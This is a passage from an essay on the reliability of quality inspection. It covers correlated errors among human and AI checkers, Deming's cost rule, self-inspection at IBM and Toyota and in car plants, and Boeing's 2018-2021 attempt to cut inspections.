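The 20% miss rate in these examples is realistic. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) reports typical error rates of 20% to 30% for visual inspection tasks that are at all complex, with misses much more common than false alarms. Very simple accept-or-reject tasks can have error rates as low as one in a thousand. Recent studies of liquid penetrant testing, which uses a dye to reveal surface cracks, found detection rates of around 50%.

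In one of the larger experiments, Judi See, a human factors researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, had 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex examine 140 parts for eight kinds of defect (*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*). They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly better than the industry average of 80%, but also rejected 35% of the good ones.

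These false alarms limit what a second inspector can add. If either of two inspectors can reject a part, and each wrongly rejects 35% of good parts independently of the other, together they will throw away 58% of the good parts. Managers facing that much scrap would be tempted to tell inspectors to be less strict, and then more defects would escape.

In a cheaper version of the second check, which See also tried, another inspector rechecked only the parts the first had judged with low or medium confidence. See's *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), a set of slides from partway through the experiment, suggested that this might help, but the final results showed that it was neither effective nor efficient. A likely weakness is that nobody rechecks a part when the first inspector is confident but wrong, so the result isn't evidence against inspecting every part twice.

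The slides also gave preliminary accuracy rates for different kinds of defect, which ranged from about 10% to 90%. Differences this large make two inspectors' misses correlate even if they work independently. Suppose that 1,000 defects are split evenly between easy ones, which each inspector misses 10% of the time, and hard ones, which each misses 90% of the time. Both inspectors would miss 5 of the easy defects and 405 of the hard ones, for a total of 410. Each misses half the defects on average, so if their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 250. The correlation between their misses is 0.64, entirely because some defects are harder to see.

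Trials for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suggest the same. Teams from commercial inspection firms used cameras to look for cracks in test specimens, and the width of a crack's opening most influenced whether they found it. A second team would presumably struggle with the same narrow cracks. Even so, the NRC's *Reliability Assessment of Remote Visual Examination* (2018) concluded that the results appeared to fit other studies in which using several inspectors improved reliability. In other cases, where examiners overlooked flaws in recorded test data, NRC inspection reports and root-cause analyses listed lack of independent review as a contributing factor, along with long hours and failure to compare results with earlier years.

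Using a different method may catch more here than adding a different person. If a crack is too narrow to show clearly on camera, an ultrasonic test is more likely to find it than a second inspector looking at the same picture.

### AI models as second checkers

AI developers now routinely use one model to check another's output. Adding more of these checkers costs little, so the correlation between their mistakes matters a great deal.

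*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of unrelated votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For k = 9 judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. More judges of the same sort would hardly help, since the total cannot exceed 1/r, here 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the roughly 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

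A natural response is to use models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models, counting how often two of them accepted the same false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' internal states it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. For individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A modest fall in correlation helps little if the new checker is less accurate. In the example of 1,000 defects, a fall of 0.1 would stop only 16 more escapes.

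More capable models may also share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Both papers predate the models of late 2026, so the trend may have changed. If it has not, a lab that checks its newest model with a closely related one gets an accurate checker that makes many of the same mistakes.

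People's errors may be more varied than those of AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three AI models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Forecasting is a different task from finding defects, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a human checker could catch defects that another model would miss.

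### Does a second checker make the first one careless?

So far we have assumed that the first checker works just as hard after a second is added. Deming doubted this. According to Baudin, he thought that several inspections of the same product dilute responsibility, because each inspector can rely on the others. Automatic test equipment does not have this problem, because a machine tests just as thoroughly when another machine comes after it.

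After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that extra guards could backfire in three ways. An added guard might be the insider who helps the terrorists, guards might shirk because others are on duty, and managers who feel safer might take more risks.

Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force also allows rules that protect against insiders. With enough guards, a site can require two people wherever one person alone could cause a catastrophe. Russia's nuclear weapons guards work in threes. Bunn's point also applies to shirking, since a manager can give each person a definite duty instead of making two people jointly responsible for everything.

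Deming and Sagan gave plausible reasons for people to slacken, but neither measured how much a checker's miss rate rises when a second checker is added. Suppose each checker misses 20% of defects when working alone. If their misses are unrelated, both would have to start missing 45% before the pair let through as many defects as one checker alone. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the break-even point is only 31%. Slackening is therefore a much bigger threat when the checkers share blind spots.

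### Deming's all-or-none rule

A second check can reduce the number of missed defects and still cost more than it saves. Deming's cost rule, which Papadakis applied to factory cases, compares the cost of checking with the cost of missed defects. The rule holds only under certain conditions, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains for materials arriving at a factory.

Let k1 be the cost of checking one item and k2 the cost of one escape. Without inspection, defects cost the firm an average of p × k2 per item. With perfect inspection, the firm pays k1 per item and has no escapes. So it should inspect everything when k1 is less than p × k2, that is, when

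p > k1/k2

Inspecting only some of the items is never the cheapest policy. If the firm inspects a fraction f, its average cost is f·k1 + (1 − f)·p·k2. This cost changes linearly with f, so it is lowest when the firm inspects either every item or none.

When a process is stable, sampling does not help identify bad batches, because the number of defects in a sample is unrelated to the number in the rest of the batch. Puntel, in a thesis that discusses sampling plans, notes that Deming relied here on a theorem that Alexander Mood published in 1943. Samples are still useful for finding out whether the process is stable.

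Real inspectors miss things, so a check prevents only a share d of escapes. The firm should then inspect when p > k1/(d·k2). A second check prevents only what the first missed and the second finds, which is a share q(1 − q)(1 − r) of all defects. It is worth paying for when

p > k1 / (q(1 − q)(1 − r)·k2)

Suppose 1,000 items contain 20 defects. A check costs $2 per item, each checker misses 20% of defects, and the checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5.

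| | Escapes prevented | Cost of checking | Saving if an escape costs $50 | Saving if an escape costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 16 | $2,000 | $800 | $1,600,000 |
| Second check | 1.6 | About $2,000 | $80 | $160,000 |

For the cheap escaped defect, even one check would lose money unless the defect rate reached 5%. For the expensive one, a second check saves about 80 times what it costs, even when it tends to miss the same defects as the first. It would be worth having even if only one item in 4,000 were defective.

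False alarms would change the calculation for cheap goods but would hardly matter where a missed defect is expensive. An inspector who rejected 35% of good items, as See's inspectors did, would reject 343 of the 980 good items here. Replacing them at $10 each would add $3,430 to the cost of the check.

The rule requires someone to know p. A run of n tests without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one program passed all 200 of its initial tests and then failed 9,656 times in a million, or almost 1%. Showing that fewer than one item in 40,000 is defective would take about 120,000 tests without a failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software on which lives depend, nobody can run enough tests to establish the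 tiny failure rates required, or to show that separately written programs fail independently at those rates. A firm that can't run enough tests therefore knows neither p nor r.

It may not know k2 either. Deming wrote in 1975 that "no dollar-value can be placed on the unhappiness of a customer" or on the business lost as a result. A rough guess may be good enough for ordinary goods, because a firm that guesses wrong can see its losses and adjust.

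The rule doesn't help when the loss is irreversible, because it minimises average cost over many items. It suits a firm that can offset a few bad outcomes against many good ones. If a single escape could kill many people or destroy the firm, there may be no later items over which to average. Entering a huge figure for k2 will justify almost any number of checks without showing how many are enough. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for anything that could make all their backups fail together, and change the design to remove it.

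## Factories where workers checked their own work

Some factories that handed inspection to production workers improved enough, or outperformed their competitors by enough, to make up for losing a good inspector. These factories are the strongest evidence for making inspection part of production. But nearly all of them made many other changes in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much the change in inspection mattered.

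### Machine operators at IBM

Until 1944, set-up men at IBM's plant in Endicott, New York, prepared each machine for a job, and inspectors checked the parts it made. That year, on the initiative of IBM's chairman, the machine operators began to do both tasks themselves. The change was permanent and affected several hundred people.

Charles Walker, a researcher at Yale, described the results in the Harvard Business Review in 1950. *The Information Processing Component of Job Design* (Buchanan, 1978) reports that quality improved, the plant lost less to scrap, and workers and machines spent less time idle. Set-up and inspection costs fell by 95%.

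That last figure is about money, and Buchanan gives no numbers for quality or scrap. Some of the saving may also be bookkeeping, because operators still spent time setting up and inspecting, and IBM may have counted those hours as production. The fall in idle time is easier to believe, because operators no longer had to wait for someone else to prepare the machine or approve a part. An operator who measures the first part can also correct a badly adjusted machine before making the second.

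Buchanan consulted a longer account of the plant, which Walker and a colleague wrote in 1948, and found that IBM had reorganised almost everything. Between 1940 and 1947 the workforce nearly doubled and the training staff grew by 450%. IBM cut the levels of authority from six to four and gave each supervisor fewer people. Parts now went straight from one operation to the next instead of returning to a central store each time. Buchanan called Endicott "completely uncontrolled" as an experiment, and thought that only the saving in set-up and inspection costs clearly came from the change in operators' jobs.

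Some of these other changes probably made self-inspection work better. IBM had abolished piecework in 1936, so operators did not lose pay when they rejected their own parts. Once parts went straight to the next operation, a bad one would cause trouble within hours, while the person who made it could still remember what happened. The plant was also growing fast, so the displaced inspectors could presumably find other work there.

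A small experiment at a maker of hospital appliances allowed a clearer before-and-after comparison. *Job Content and Worker Responses* (Clowe, 1969) describes the experiment, which a researcher named Marks ran on a mechanically paced assembly line of 29 people. Marks first switched off the pacing, and output fell. Workers then moved to individual stations, where each fetched the parts, assembled the whole product and inspected it. Over six days in this final layout, defects were a quarter of the line's average. Output was lower at first but passed the old standard on the sixth day.

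Cutting defects by three quarters would make up for losing an inspector who catches 75% of them. However, six days is a short time, and people often work differently when they know someone is studying them. Clowe does not say who counted the defects. If the workers did, some of the fall could be due to defects they did not record.

The workers were also building a complete product for the first time, which may improve quality no matter who inspects it. Buchanan cites British research from 1951 in which one woman assembling whole hearing aids did better on both output and quality than a line of ten people making the same product. Buchanan doesn't mention any change in who inspected the work.

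### How Toyota stops the line

Toyota's production system began with weaving. Sakichi Toyoda, whose son founded the car company, built looms that stopped by themselves when a thread broke, instead of weaving faulty cloth until somebody noticed. After the Second World War, Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who did most to develop the system, applied the same idea to making engines and then to assembling cars.

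When a worker on the assembly line finds a problem, such as a bolt that will not tighten, the worker pulls a cord, and a lit board shows which station needs help. The line keeps moving while a team leader comes over. It stops when the car reaches a marked point at the end of the station, unless the two of them have solved the problem and cancelled the signal. Automatic machines have sensors that detect a fault and stop the machine.

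Many pulls never stop the line, so workers can ask for help over a small doubt without halting the plant. They also need to know what counts as abnormal. Toyota specifies the steps, order and timing of each job, so a worker who has fallen behind can see it within seconds. According to *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992), teams of production workers in plants of this kind write and revise these specifications themselves, in as much detail as an industrial engineer would.

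Repairing the car deals with one defect, and the next step is to find its cause. Ohno taught people to do this by asking "why?" five times. In his example, a machine had stopped because an overload blew its fuse. The overload came from a bearing that wasn't getting enough oil because the oil pump was working badly. The pump's shaft had worn down because there was no strainer to keep out scraps of metal. Adding a strainer kept the fault from coming back, whereas replacing only the fuse would have restarted the machine until the next overload.

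Toyota also keeps very small stocks of parts, partly so that defects show up sooner. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos compared Toyota's Takaoka plant, which held about two hours' worth of parts, with a General Motors plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, which held about two weeks' worth. If a supplier's machine began to spoil every part, workers at Takaoka would probably find out the same day, while Framingham could have two weeks of bad parts in the building before anyone tried to fit one. Small stocks also make each stoppage more expensive, which gives managers a reason to fix the cause. MacDuffie and Krafcik call the system "fragile" because one late delivery can shut the whole plant.

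### Source inspection and mistake-proofing

Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer who taught at Toyota, thought that catching a defect within seconds was still too late. He proposed source inspection, which means checking for the error or condition that would cause a defect before the defect exists. An example is checking that two parts sit correctly before welding them, instead of inspecting the finished weld.

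Shingo preferred to build the check into the equipment. At one factory, workers who assembled a small switch had to put a spring under each of its two buttons, and they sometimes forgot one. Telling them to be careful worked only for a while. Shingo had them start each switch by putting two springs in a small dish. If a spring was still in the dish at the end, the worker knew the switch was missing one. This is mistake-proofing (*poka-yoke* in Japanese), a simple device or arrangement that makes a mistake impossible or obvious.

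Workers use the dish to check every switch, so mistake-proofing involves more inspection than sampling by a department. This can make sense under Deming's cost rule, because glancing at a dish costs almost nothing. The dish also removes one cause of the defects that even a stable process produces.

A device still works when the worker is tired or has misunderstood the job, but it catches only the mistakes its designer thought of. If the drawing calls for two springs when it should call for three, a dish with two springs in it won't reveal the error.

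Shingo had little faith in workers' unaided checks of their own work, because workers might be lenient with an item they had made or forget to check it. One of his remedies was to have the next worker on the line check the previous worker's operation before starting. Production staff still do the inspection under this arrangement, but it is not strictly self-inspection, and it gives some protection against one person's blind spots.

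### The inspectors Toyota kept

Toyota kept final inspection. Its plants check the brakes, headlights and wheel alignment of finished cars and test them for water leaks, and inspectors look over the bodywork. Quality staff also re-examine some cars that have already passed, as a demanding customer might. This audit measures how good the first inspection is, much as Deming wanted someone to re-inspect small samples. These checks did not prevent the later certification scandals at Japanese carmakers.

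Readers of the management literature could easily miss these inspectors. Baudin notes that enthusiasts for lean production, the Western name for methods like Toyota's, tend to ignore inspection because they consider it work that adds no value. Aerospace companies, including Boeing, later followed the car makers in moving away from mass inspection.

If a final inspector at Toyota finds a loose trim panel, somebody repairs the car, and the workers who fitted the panel hear about it. Inspectors still catch defects, but the line passes on far fewer of them, so a smaller group of inspectors can do the job. Their findings are useful mainly as information about the line.

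### Air conditioners in America and Japan

David Garvin of Harvard Business School compared American and Japanese makers of room air conditioners. He analysed each step of manufacturing and handed out hundreds of questionnaires, according to Flower (1990). In 1981 and 1982 he visited almost all the American plants, as well as plants in Japan. Assembly lines in the two countries had similar layouts.

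American air-conditioner manufacturers had a median of 63.5 assembly-line defects per 100 units, while Japanese manufacturers had fewer than one, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan enters as quality competitor in hot US air-conditioner market* (1983). The Japanese manufacturers' rate of service calls in the first year of warranty was almost 17 times lower than the American average.

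American managers objected to the first comparison. Irwin Hersh, a vice president at Emerson Quiet Kool, said that companies defined defects differently and that Emerson counted dots in the paint and crooked labels. His objection is reasonable for defects on the line but hardly applies to service calls, since few people call a repairer about a crooked label. Customers may complain more readily in one country than in the other, but probably not 17 times more readily. The gap was much smaller after sale than on the line, presumably because American plants repaired many of the defects they found, and perhaps also because they counted more trivial ones.

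Hewlett-Packard had a similar experience with memory chips, and its comparison avoided the problem of definitions. From 1977 it bought the same kind of chip from American and Japanese suppliers and put all of them through its standard inspection. T. R. Reid reported for the Alicia Patterson Foundation in 1983 that the Japanese chips were far more likely to pass, and that computers containing them ran much longer without a memory failure. By that year, American suppliers had nearly caught up, according to the Hewlett-Packard executive who had announced the finding. Hewlett-Packard's inspection, which was separate from the suppliers' own checks, had revealed the difference.

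Garvin attributed the Japanese lead in air conditioners to "doing the little things right". Japanese plants reviewed their defect data every day, while the best American company did so ten times a month. Repairers' reports reached Japanese factories in a week to a month. In America they took a month to a year and were vaguer. Line supervisors at most Japanese plants believed that quality was the top priority, while most American supervisors said that meeting the production schedule was.

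These habits all concern how quickly a plant learns about defects and whether it acts on them. The plants also differed in many other ways, and Garvin did not test what happens when a plant moves its inspectors and changes nothing else. Belding Products, an American company that made air conditioners for Frigidaire and other brands, tried to copy the Japanese results. It began to review its data on rejects daily instead of filing them away, and to rate suppliers by their share of bad parts. It also created a new post outside the production line with responsibility for quality. The person in that post ran quality circles and had direct access to the company's president.

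### Seventy car plants

The largest body of evidence comes from the International Motor Vehicle Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the source of *The Machine That Changed the World*. Its researchers surveyed 70 assembly plants belonging to 24 companies and published results from data for 1989 and 1990. Their main measure of quality came from the market research firm J. D. Power, which asked a random sample of American buyers about their cars after three months. *The International Assembly Plant Study* (MacDuffie and Pil, 2012) explains that the researchers counted only problems an assembly plant could control, such as water leaks, rattles and poor paint. They left out engine and transmission problems and other faults that came from design or suppliers.

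This is a good measure for judging self-inspection because it counts defects that got past the factory's checks and does not come from the factory's own inspectors. Womack, Jones and Roos reported averages of 60 defects per 100 cars for plants in Japan, 65 for Japanese-owned plants in North America, 82 for American-owned plants there and 97 for plants in Europe. For plants that did not sell cars in the United States, they estimated the figure from other data.

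The plants with fewer defects did not generally use more labour. Japanese plants took an average of 16.8 hours of work per car, compared with 24.9 at American-owned plants in North America and 35.3 at European-owned plants in Europe. The researchers adjusted these figures for the size of the car, its optional equipment and which jobs each plant did itself. MacDuffie and Pil argue that even a measurement error of 20% would leave a large gap. Nationality does not fully explain the differences, since the slowest Japanese plant took 25.9 hours, longer than the average American-owned one.

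MacDuffie and Krafcik analysed 62 of the plants, leaving out those that made luxury or specialist cars. They scored each plant on how closely it resembled lean production. Half the score covered stocks of parts and space for repairs. The other half covered the treatment of workers, including teams, training, pay and who did the inspecting. Dividing the plants at the average score and the average level of automation gave four groups:

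| | Nearer to mass production | Nearer to lean production |
|---|---|---|
| Less automated | 104 defects per 100 cars; 41 hours per car | 73 defects per 100 cars; 35 hours per car |
| More automated | 79 defects per 100 cars; 30 hours per car | 49 defects per 100 cars; 22 hours per car |

Among less automated plants, lean plants had 30% fewer defects than mass-production plants, although very few plants were both lean and lightly automated. Among more automated plants, lean plants had 38% fewer. Across the 45 plants with suitable data, the correlation between the lean score and defects was −0.63. It shrank to −0.23 when MacDuffie and Krafcik held the treatment of workers constant, and to −0.37 when they held stocks and repair space constant. The treatment of workers was therefore more closely related to quality than stocks and repair space were.

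Part of the overall correlation may be circular. A plant that makes few defects, for whatever reason, needs little space for repairs, and a small repair area raises its lean score. The survey also compared different plants at a single point in time, so it could not show whether a given plant improved after adopting these methods.

### Did moving the inspectors make the difference?

None of these studies can settle that question. In MacDuffie and Krafcik's score, inspection by production workers is one part of a set of ten measures of how a plant treats its workers. If all the measures carry equal weight, it makes up at most about a twentieth of the total, so a plant could score well or badly regardless of how many separate inspectors it had.

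Design is another possible explanation, since newer models tend to be easier to build. Of the other factors that MacDuffie and Krafcik checked, the age of the design had the most influence, but allowing for it did not change their basic results. The researchers had no good measure of how easy each car was to assemble. *The Machine That Changed the World* relied on companies' reputations among a small number of people, which MacDuffie and Pil concede was "hardly valid" as evidence about a particular car. The researchers also did not collect data on relations with suppliers until the next round of the survey.

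The NUMMI plant in Fremont, California, rules out more explanations than the averages do. General Motors closed the plant in 1982, and it reopened two years later as a joint venture under Toyota's management, with mostly the same workers and the same union. According to Womack, Jones and Roos, by 1987 NUMMI had 45 assembly defects per 100 cars, the same as Toyota's Takaoka plant and a third of the 135 at GM's Framingham plant. Toyota's results evidently did not require a Japanese workforce. But NUMMI also built a car that Toyota had designed, sent hundreds of employees to Japan for training, and promised to avoid layoffs except in an emergency. The comparison is persuasive evidence for the whole system, but it does not show how much any one part contributed.

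Most of the researchers would have expected this. *Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing Performance* (MacDuffie, 1995) found that new working practices affected car plants' performance as connected "bundles", not individually. *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, 1995) found that a combination of new practices substantially raised productivity in steel plants, while single practices had no effect. That study measured output, not defects, but *Partial Quality Management* (Kolesar, 1995) makes a similar claim about quality, that control charts or quality circles brought little benefit to firms that tried them without a wider programme.

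Self-inspection can depend on other practices, such as job security. Workers who find a way to prevent a defect may also eliminate the job of whoever repairs it. MacDuffie and Krafcik thought a commitment to secure employment was probably essential, and that Japanese-owned plants in America earned their workers' loyalty each time sales fell and nobody lost a job. A firm that introduces self-inspection by dismissing inspectors tells the remaining workers that their jobs aren't secure.

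Half-finished changes are risky too. MacDuffie and Krafcik call the stage between mass and lean production "treacherous", because a plant in a crisis tends to restore its old stocks and inspectors. Some plants closed their repair areas gradually, roping off or repainting more of the floor each week, so they could see whether the line ran well with less repair space before they removed more.

### Conditions for successful self-inspection

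The successful plants had five things in common, although the record for Endicott is too thin to confirm them all.

1. Defects were visible at once. A missing spring or a part that will not fit shows up within minutes. The car studies counted faults that owners noticed in the first three months, so they are weak evidence about self-inspection for defects that stay hidden for years.
2. The process was stable. Workers repeated the same specified operations many times a day, so an abnormality stood out and a lasting fix paid off thousands of times. A plant that makes something new each time has less chance of either.
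3. Workers had real stop authority. At Toyota a worker could signal a problem, get help within the minute and stop the line if the help was not enough. A cord would have been worth much less in the American air-conditioner plants, where most supervisors put the schedule first.
4. People had the time and skill to fix causes. Toyota expected a stoppage to lead to a permanent change, and lean plants trained production workers in statistics and problem-solving. Without this, the people on the line would only have taken over the old inspectors' job of finding the same defects again and again.
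5. Somebody outside production still counted defects. Toyota kept its final inspectors and auditors, Hewlett-Packard tested the chips it bought, and Garvin and the car researchers had service calls and a survey of owners. These counts could show that quality had really improved, and they would also have shown if it had got worse.

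## Boeing's attempt to remove inspections

In late 2018 Boeing told the union at its Seattle-area factories that it planned to drop thousands of quality checks and have mechanics confirm their own work. Boeing had just over 3,000 inspectors there and planned to cut about 450 of their jobs in 2019 and possibly as many again in 2020, Gates reported in *Boeing revamps quality control* in January 2019. Boeing called the programme Quality Transformation and modelled it on car plants. Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, who ran it, had worked in the car industry for more than 32 years, including some at Toyota in California.

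Boeing had tried before to move inspection work to production staff. The *PSI Majority Staff Memorandum* (2024), from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a 2015 policy that let manufacturing technicians accept the results of some functional tests without the quality department. The aircraft regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), objected in 2016, and Boeing blamed unclear wording. In November 2017 the FAA wrote to Gonzalez-Beltran that Boeing was replacing physical inspections with "verifications", meaning indirect evidence from data and analysis, and called this "not acceptable". Boeing promised in January 2018 to revise its documents, and by the end of that year it had a larger plan. Gonzalez-Beltran said that the FAA now "endorse and understand this". The FAA's spokesman said only that Boeing was changing its methods, that the inspection requirements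 had not changed, and that the FAA would monitor progress.

### Smart tools and fewer inspectors

Part of the plan was ordinary defect prevention. To join a 787's wing to its body, a mechanic measures small gaps at 120 bolts so that Boeing can make a shim to fill each one. Mechanics used to do this by trial and error with a feeler gauge and write the results in a ledger. Boeing gave them an electronic ribbon that measures the gaps and sends the figures straight to the shop that makes the shims. Inspectors kept checking every aircraft after the ribbon arrived, and moved to occasional checks only when the data showed few defects. Engineers also redesigned some electrical connectors so that nobody could join the wrong wires.

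Boeing also argued against inspection itself. Gonzalez-Beltran said that inspections were "at best 87 percent effective" at finding defects, and that everybody depended on "a second person to come around". Boeing's internal talking points for managers included the argument that mechanics who verify their own work do not have to wait for an inspector. For many parts, inspectors would check one in 100 or one in 1,000 instead of all.

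Boeing told GeekWire that it would remove second checks only from processes "proven to be stable", keep them for critical safety operations, and reassign the displaced inspectors to preventing defects. The union answered that Boeing had never shown it what counted as stable. Gates reported in *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* that Boeing's spokesman used "stable" to describe processes in which few defects turn up. In Deming's sense, a stable process can still be a bad one. Under Boeing's definition, a process can become "stable" merely because people have stopped looking hard for defects.

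Two inspectors told Gates anonymously that Boeing had already dropped some inspections. In some areas nobody still checked that holes were accurate, and mechanics could close up part of an aircraft without an inspector checking it first. Inspectors had also stopped checking the bolts on a fixture that holds large fuselage panels while a crane lifts them. Boeing had introduced that check more than a decade earlier, after a bolt gave way and the crane almost dropped a panel. A check like this could find nothing for years and still be worth keeping, so a low defect count is a poor reason to remove it.

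One of the inspectors added that he expected more defects because many experienced mechanics had left and their replacements had little or no experience. Boeing's later troubles with untrained staff make this complaint hard to dismiss, even though inspectors had their own jobs to protect.

### The failed sample of 2018

Boeing did have a safeguard called Process Monitoring. Auditors from a separate department picked jobs at random and watched the mechanics do them. As long as enough jobs in a category were done correctly, Boeing needed fewer inspections there. If the sample failed, inspectors had to go back to checking finished jobs until ten aircraft in a row met the standard.

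A sample of "bond and ground" work on the 747, 767 and 777 failed in the last three months of 2018. This work gives static electricity and lightning a continuous path out of the airframe. Lightning that reached a badly grounded part could cause a fire or an explosion. Mechanics did 60,000 of these jobs and auditors watched 1,200. Boeing required 95% of the sampled jobs to be done correctly, but only 93% were.

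Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If 95% of all the jobs had been right, the standard error of a sample this size would be

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,200) = 0.0063, or about 0.6 percentage points

The two-point shortfall is more than three times that, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 500 samples.

If 7% of all 60,000 jobs were wrong, that makes 4,200, with a margin of error from about 3,300 to 5,100. Boeing's standard would have allowed 3,000. At the production rates Gates gives, the three lines built about 20 aircraft in those months, so each aircraft had roughly 200 incorrect grounding jobs. The true figure could be higher, since people tend to take more care when an auditor is watching. The errors could also be less serious than the figure suggests, if some mechanics broke the procedure but left a sound connection.

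Boeing's spokesman said that the system "worked as designed" because it had found the problem. That is fair, but the auditors had seen only about 84 of the 4,200 faulty jobs. An inspector who checked every job and found 87% of the faulty ones would have missed about 550, whereas sampling alone let more than 4,100 through. The spokesman also said that later checks ensured every aircraft conformed fully before delivery. How much harm the sampling did depends on how good those checks were.

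The safeguard would also have been weaker at the sampling rates Gonzalez-Beltran had in mind. Auditors watched one grounding job in 50. At one in 1,000, they would have watched 60 jobs and the standard error would have been 2.8 points, so nobody could have distinguished a score of 93% from chance variation.

Going back to inspection was a serious penalty because Boeing built aircraft slowly. It finished a 777 every six working days, a 767 every eight and a 747 every 40. If Boeing counted the ten good aircraft separately for each model, inspectors would have had to stay on the 777 line for 60 working days and on the 747 line for 400. A car plant builds ten cars in minutes, so it can find out much sooner whether a correction has worked.

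### A 20% fall in recorded defects

Boeing compiled defect figures to persuade the FAA. An internal chart from December 2018 showed 20% fewer defects per aircraft than in 2017, with only the 767 slightly worse. Gonzalez-Beltran called this the "lower hanging fruit" and expected a far bigger improvement in 2019.

Even if the 20% figure was right, defects would have had to fall by 87% to make up for removing an inspector who finds 87% of them. A 20% improvement turns 100 defects into 80, and mechanics would have to catch 67 of those themselves, or 84%, to let through no more than before. The 87% figure was Boeing's upper limit, but even an inspector who found only half of all defects would stop more of them than a 20% improvement would prevent. The comparison is a little unfair to Boeing, which planned to remove checks only from its better processes, some of which may have improved by more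 than the average.

There was also good reason to doubt the 20%. A defect enters the count only if it exists, somebody finds it and somebody writes it down:

recorded defects = defects present × share found × share written down

Suppose inspectors find 870 of 1,000 defects and record them all. The next year they again find 870 of 1,000, but they ask mechanics to fix 174 on the spot without paperwork. Recorded defects fall by 20%, to 696, even though the work has not improved.

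At a union meeting in December 2018, several inspectors said managers had pressed them to get defects fixed without a record. *Aero Mechanic*, the newspaper of District 751 of the Machinists union, later listed phrases managers had used for years, such as "work with mechanics" and "walk it back to the shop to get it fixed" (IAM District 751's *May 2019 Aero* (2019)). Another inspector told Gates that engineers could override a defect report, so some colleagues had stopped writing everything up. The FAA confirmed one complaint from Boeing's electrical centre in Everett, where staff had reworked wire bundles after inspectors accepted them, without recording the work. It had confirmed a similar complaint before. Gonzalez-Beltran said these were isolated cases of people not following procedure.

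Two confirmed complaints cannot show how much of the 20% was real. But Boeing was using the count to decide which inspections to drop, and dropping them would lower the count further, which would then look like a reason to remove more inspectors. Process Monitoring was a better measure because its auditors watched the work themselves rather than relying on inspectors' records. Its failing grade came in the same year that the chart showed an improvement.

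### How the checks came back

The union could not veto the plan, but it could bargain over its effects. In April 2019 it appointed seven experienced inspectors as full-time reviewers of what Boeing now called Verification Optimization. They had access to Boeing's data on every area where it had removed checks or planned to. They could also make spot checks and propose that Boeing restore an inspection, but Boeing decided whether to do so.

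In September 2020 Boeing restored more than 6,600 inspections of close-tolerance holes, mainly on the 767 and 777. IAM District 751 (2020) credited the reviewers and the FAA with the change, and said the work in Everett alone was enough for more than 100 inspectors. Boeing restored more checks in April 2021. The reviewers were clearly biased, since their union wanted to keep inspectors' jobs. This bias may have made them useful, because the managers who proposed the cuts were biased the other way and the reviewers could see the same data.

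Boeing also often removed inspections without telling the mechanics or training them to take over the checks, according to IAM District 751's *May 2021 AeroMechanic* (2021). A mechanic who thinks an inspector is coming has less reason to double-check the work, so neither an inspector nor the mechanic may have inspected those jobs.

The FAA came to similar conclusions in May 2021. It found no process at Boeing for deciding whether a mandatory inspection could be removed, and production staff who had the authority to inspect but lacked the necessary training. It also ruled that the quality department could not accept a functional test from documents alone, because someone who had not seen the test could not know whether the data were accurate. The FAA did not object to self-inspection in principle. One of its managers later recalled telling Boeing "we don't care who inspects, we just want it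 inspected", but said that the people who took over the inspections were less skilled than their predecessors.

Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's head of quality for commercial aircraft, told accident investigators that the company was undoing much of the programme. "I don't think that we appropriately controlled and looked at all the risks," she said, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024).

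Accounts differ on whether Boeing cut the 900 posts. Boeing said in January 2024 that it "did not reduce" them and had reinstated any checks it removed. *Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work* (Gates, 2024) also says the cuts never took place. Senator Cantwell's office (2024) and the subcommittee's September memorandum both say that Boeing eliminated the posts, but the subcommittee relied on its own June memorandum, which says only that Boeing aimed to eliminate them. The union did mention "laid-off inspectors" whom Boeing recalled in 2021. But Boeing was cutting jobs of all kinds in 2020, during the pandemic and after two fatal crashes had grounded the 737 MAX, so those layoffs may not have been part of the plan. Most likely, Boeing removed many checks for a year or two but never made the full cut in staff.

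In 2024 the FAA told the subcommittee that staff doing some fabrication and sub-assembly work near Seattle and in Salt Lake City still inspected their own output. The agency saw an inherent conflict of interest in this arrangement but thought it could succeed with "the right controls around the training and surveillance".

### The gaps in the 787

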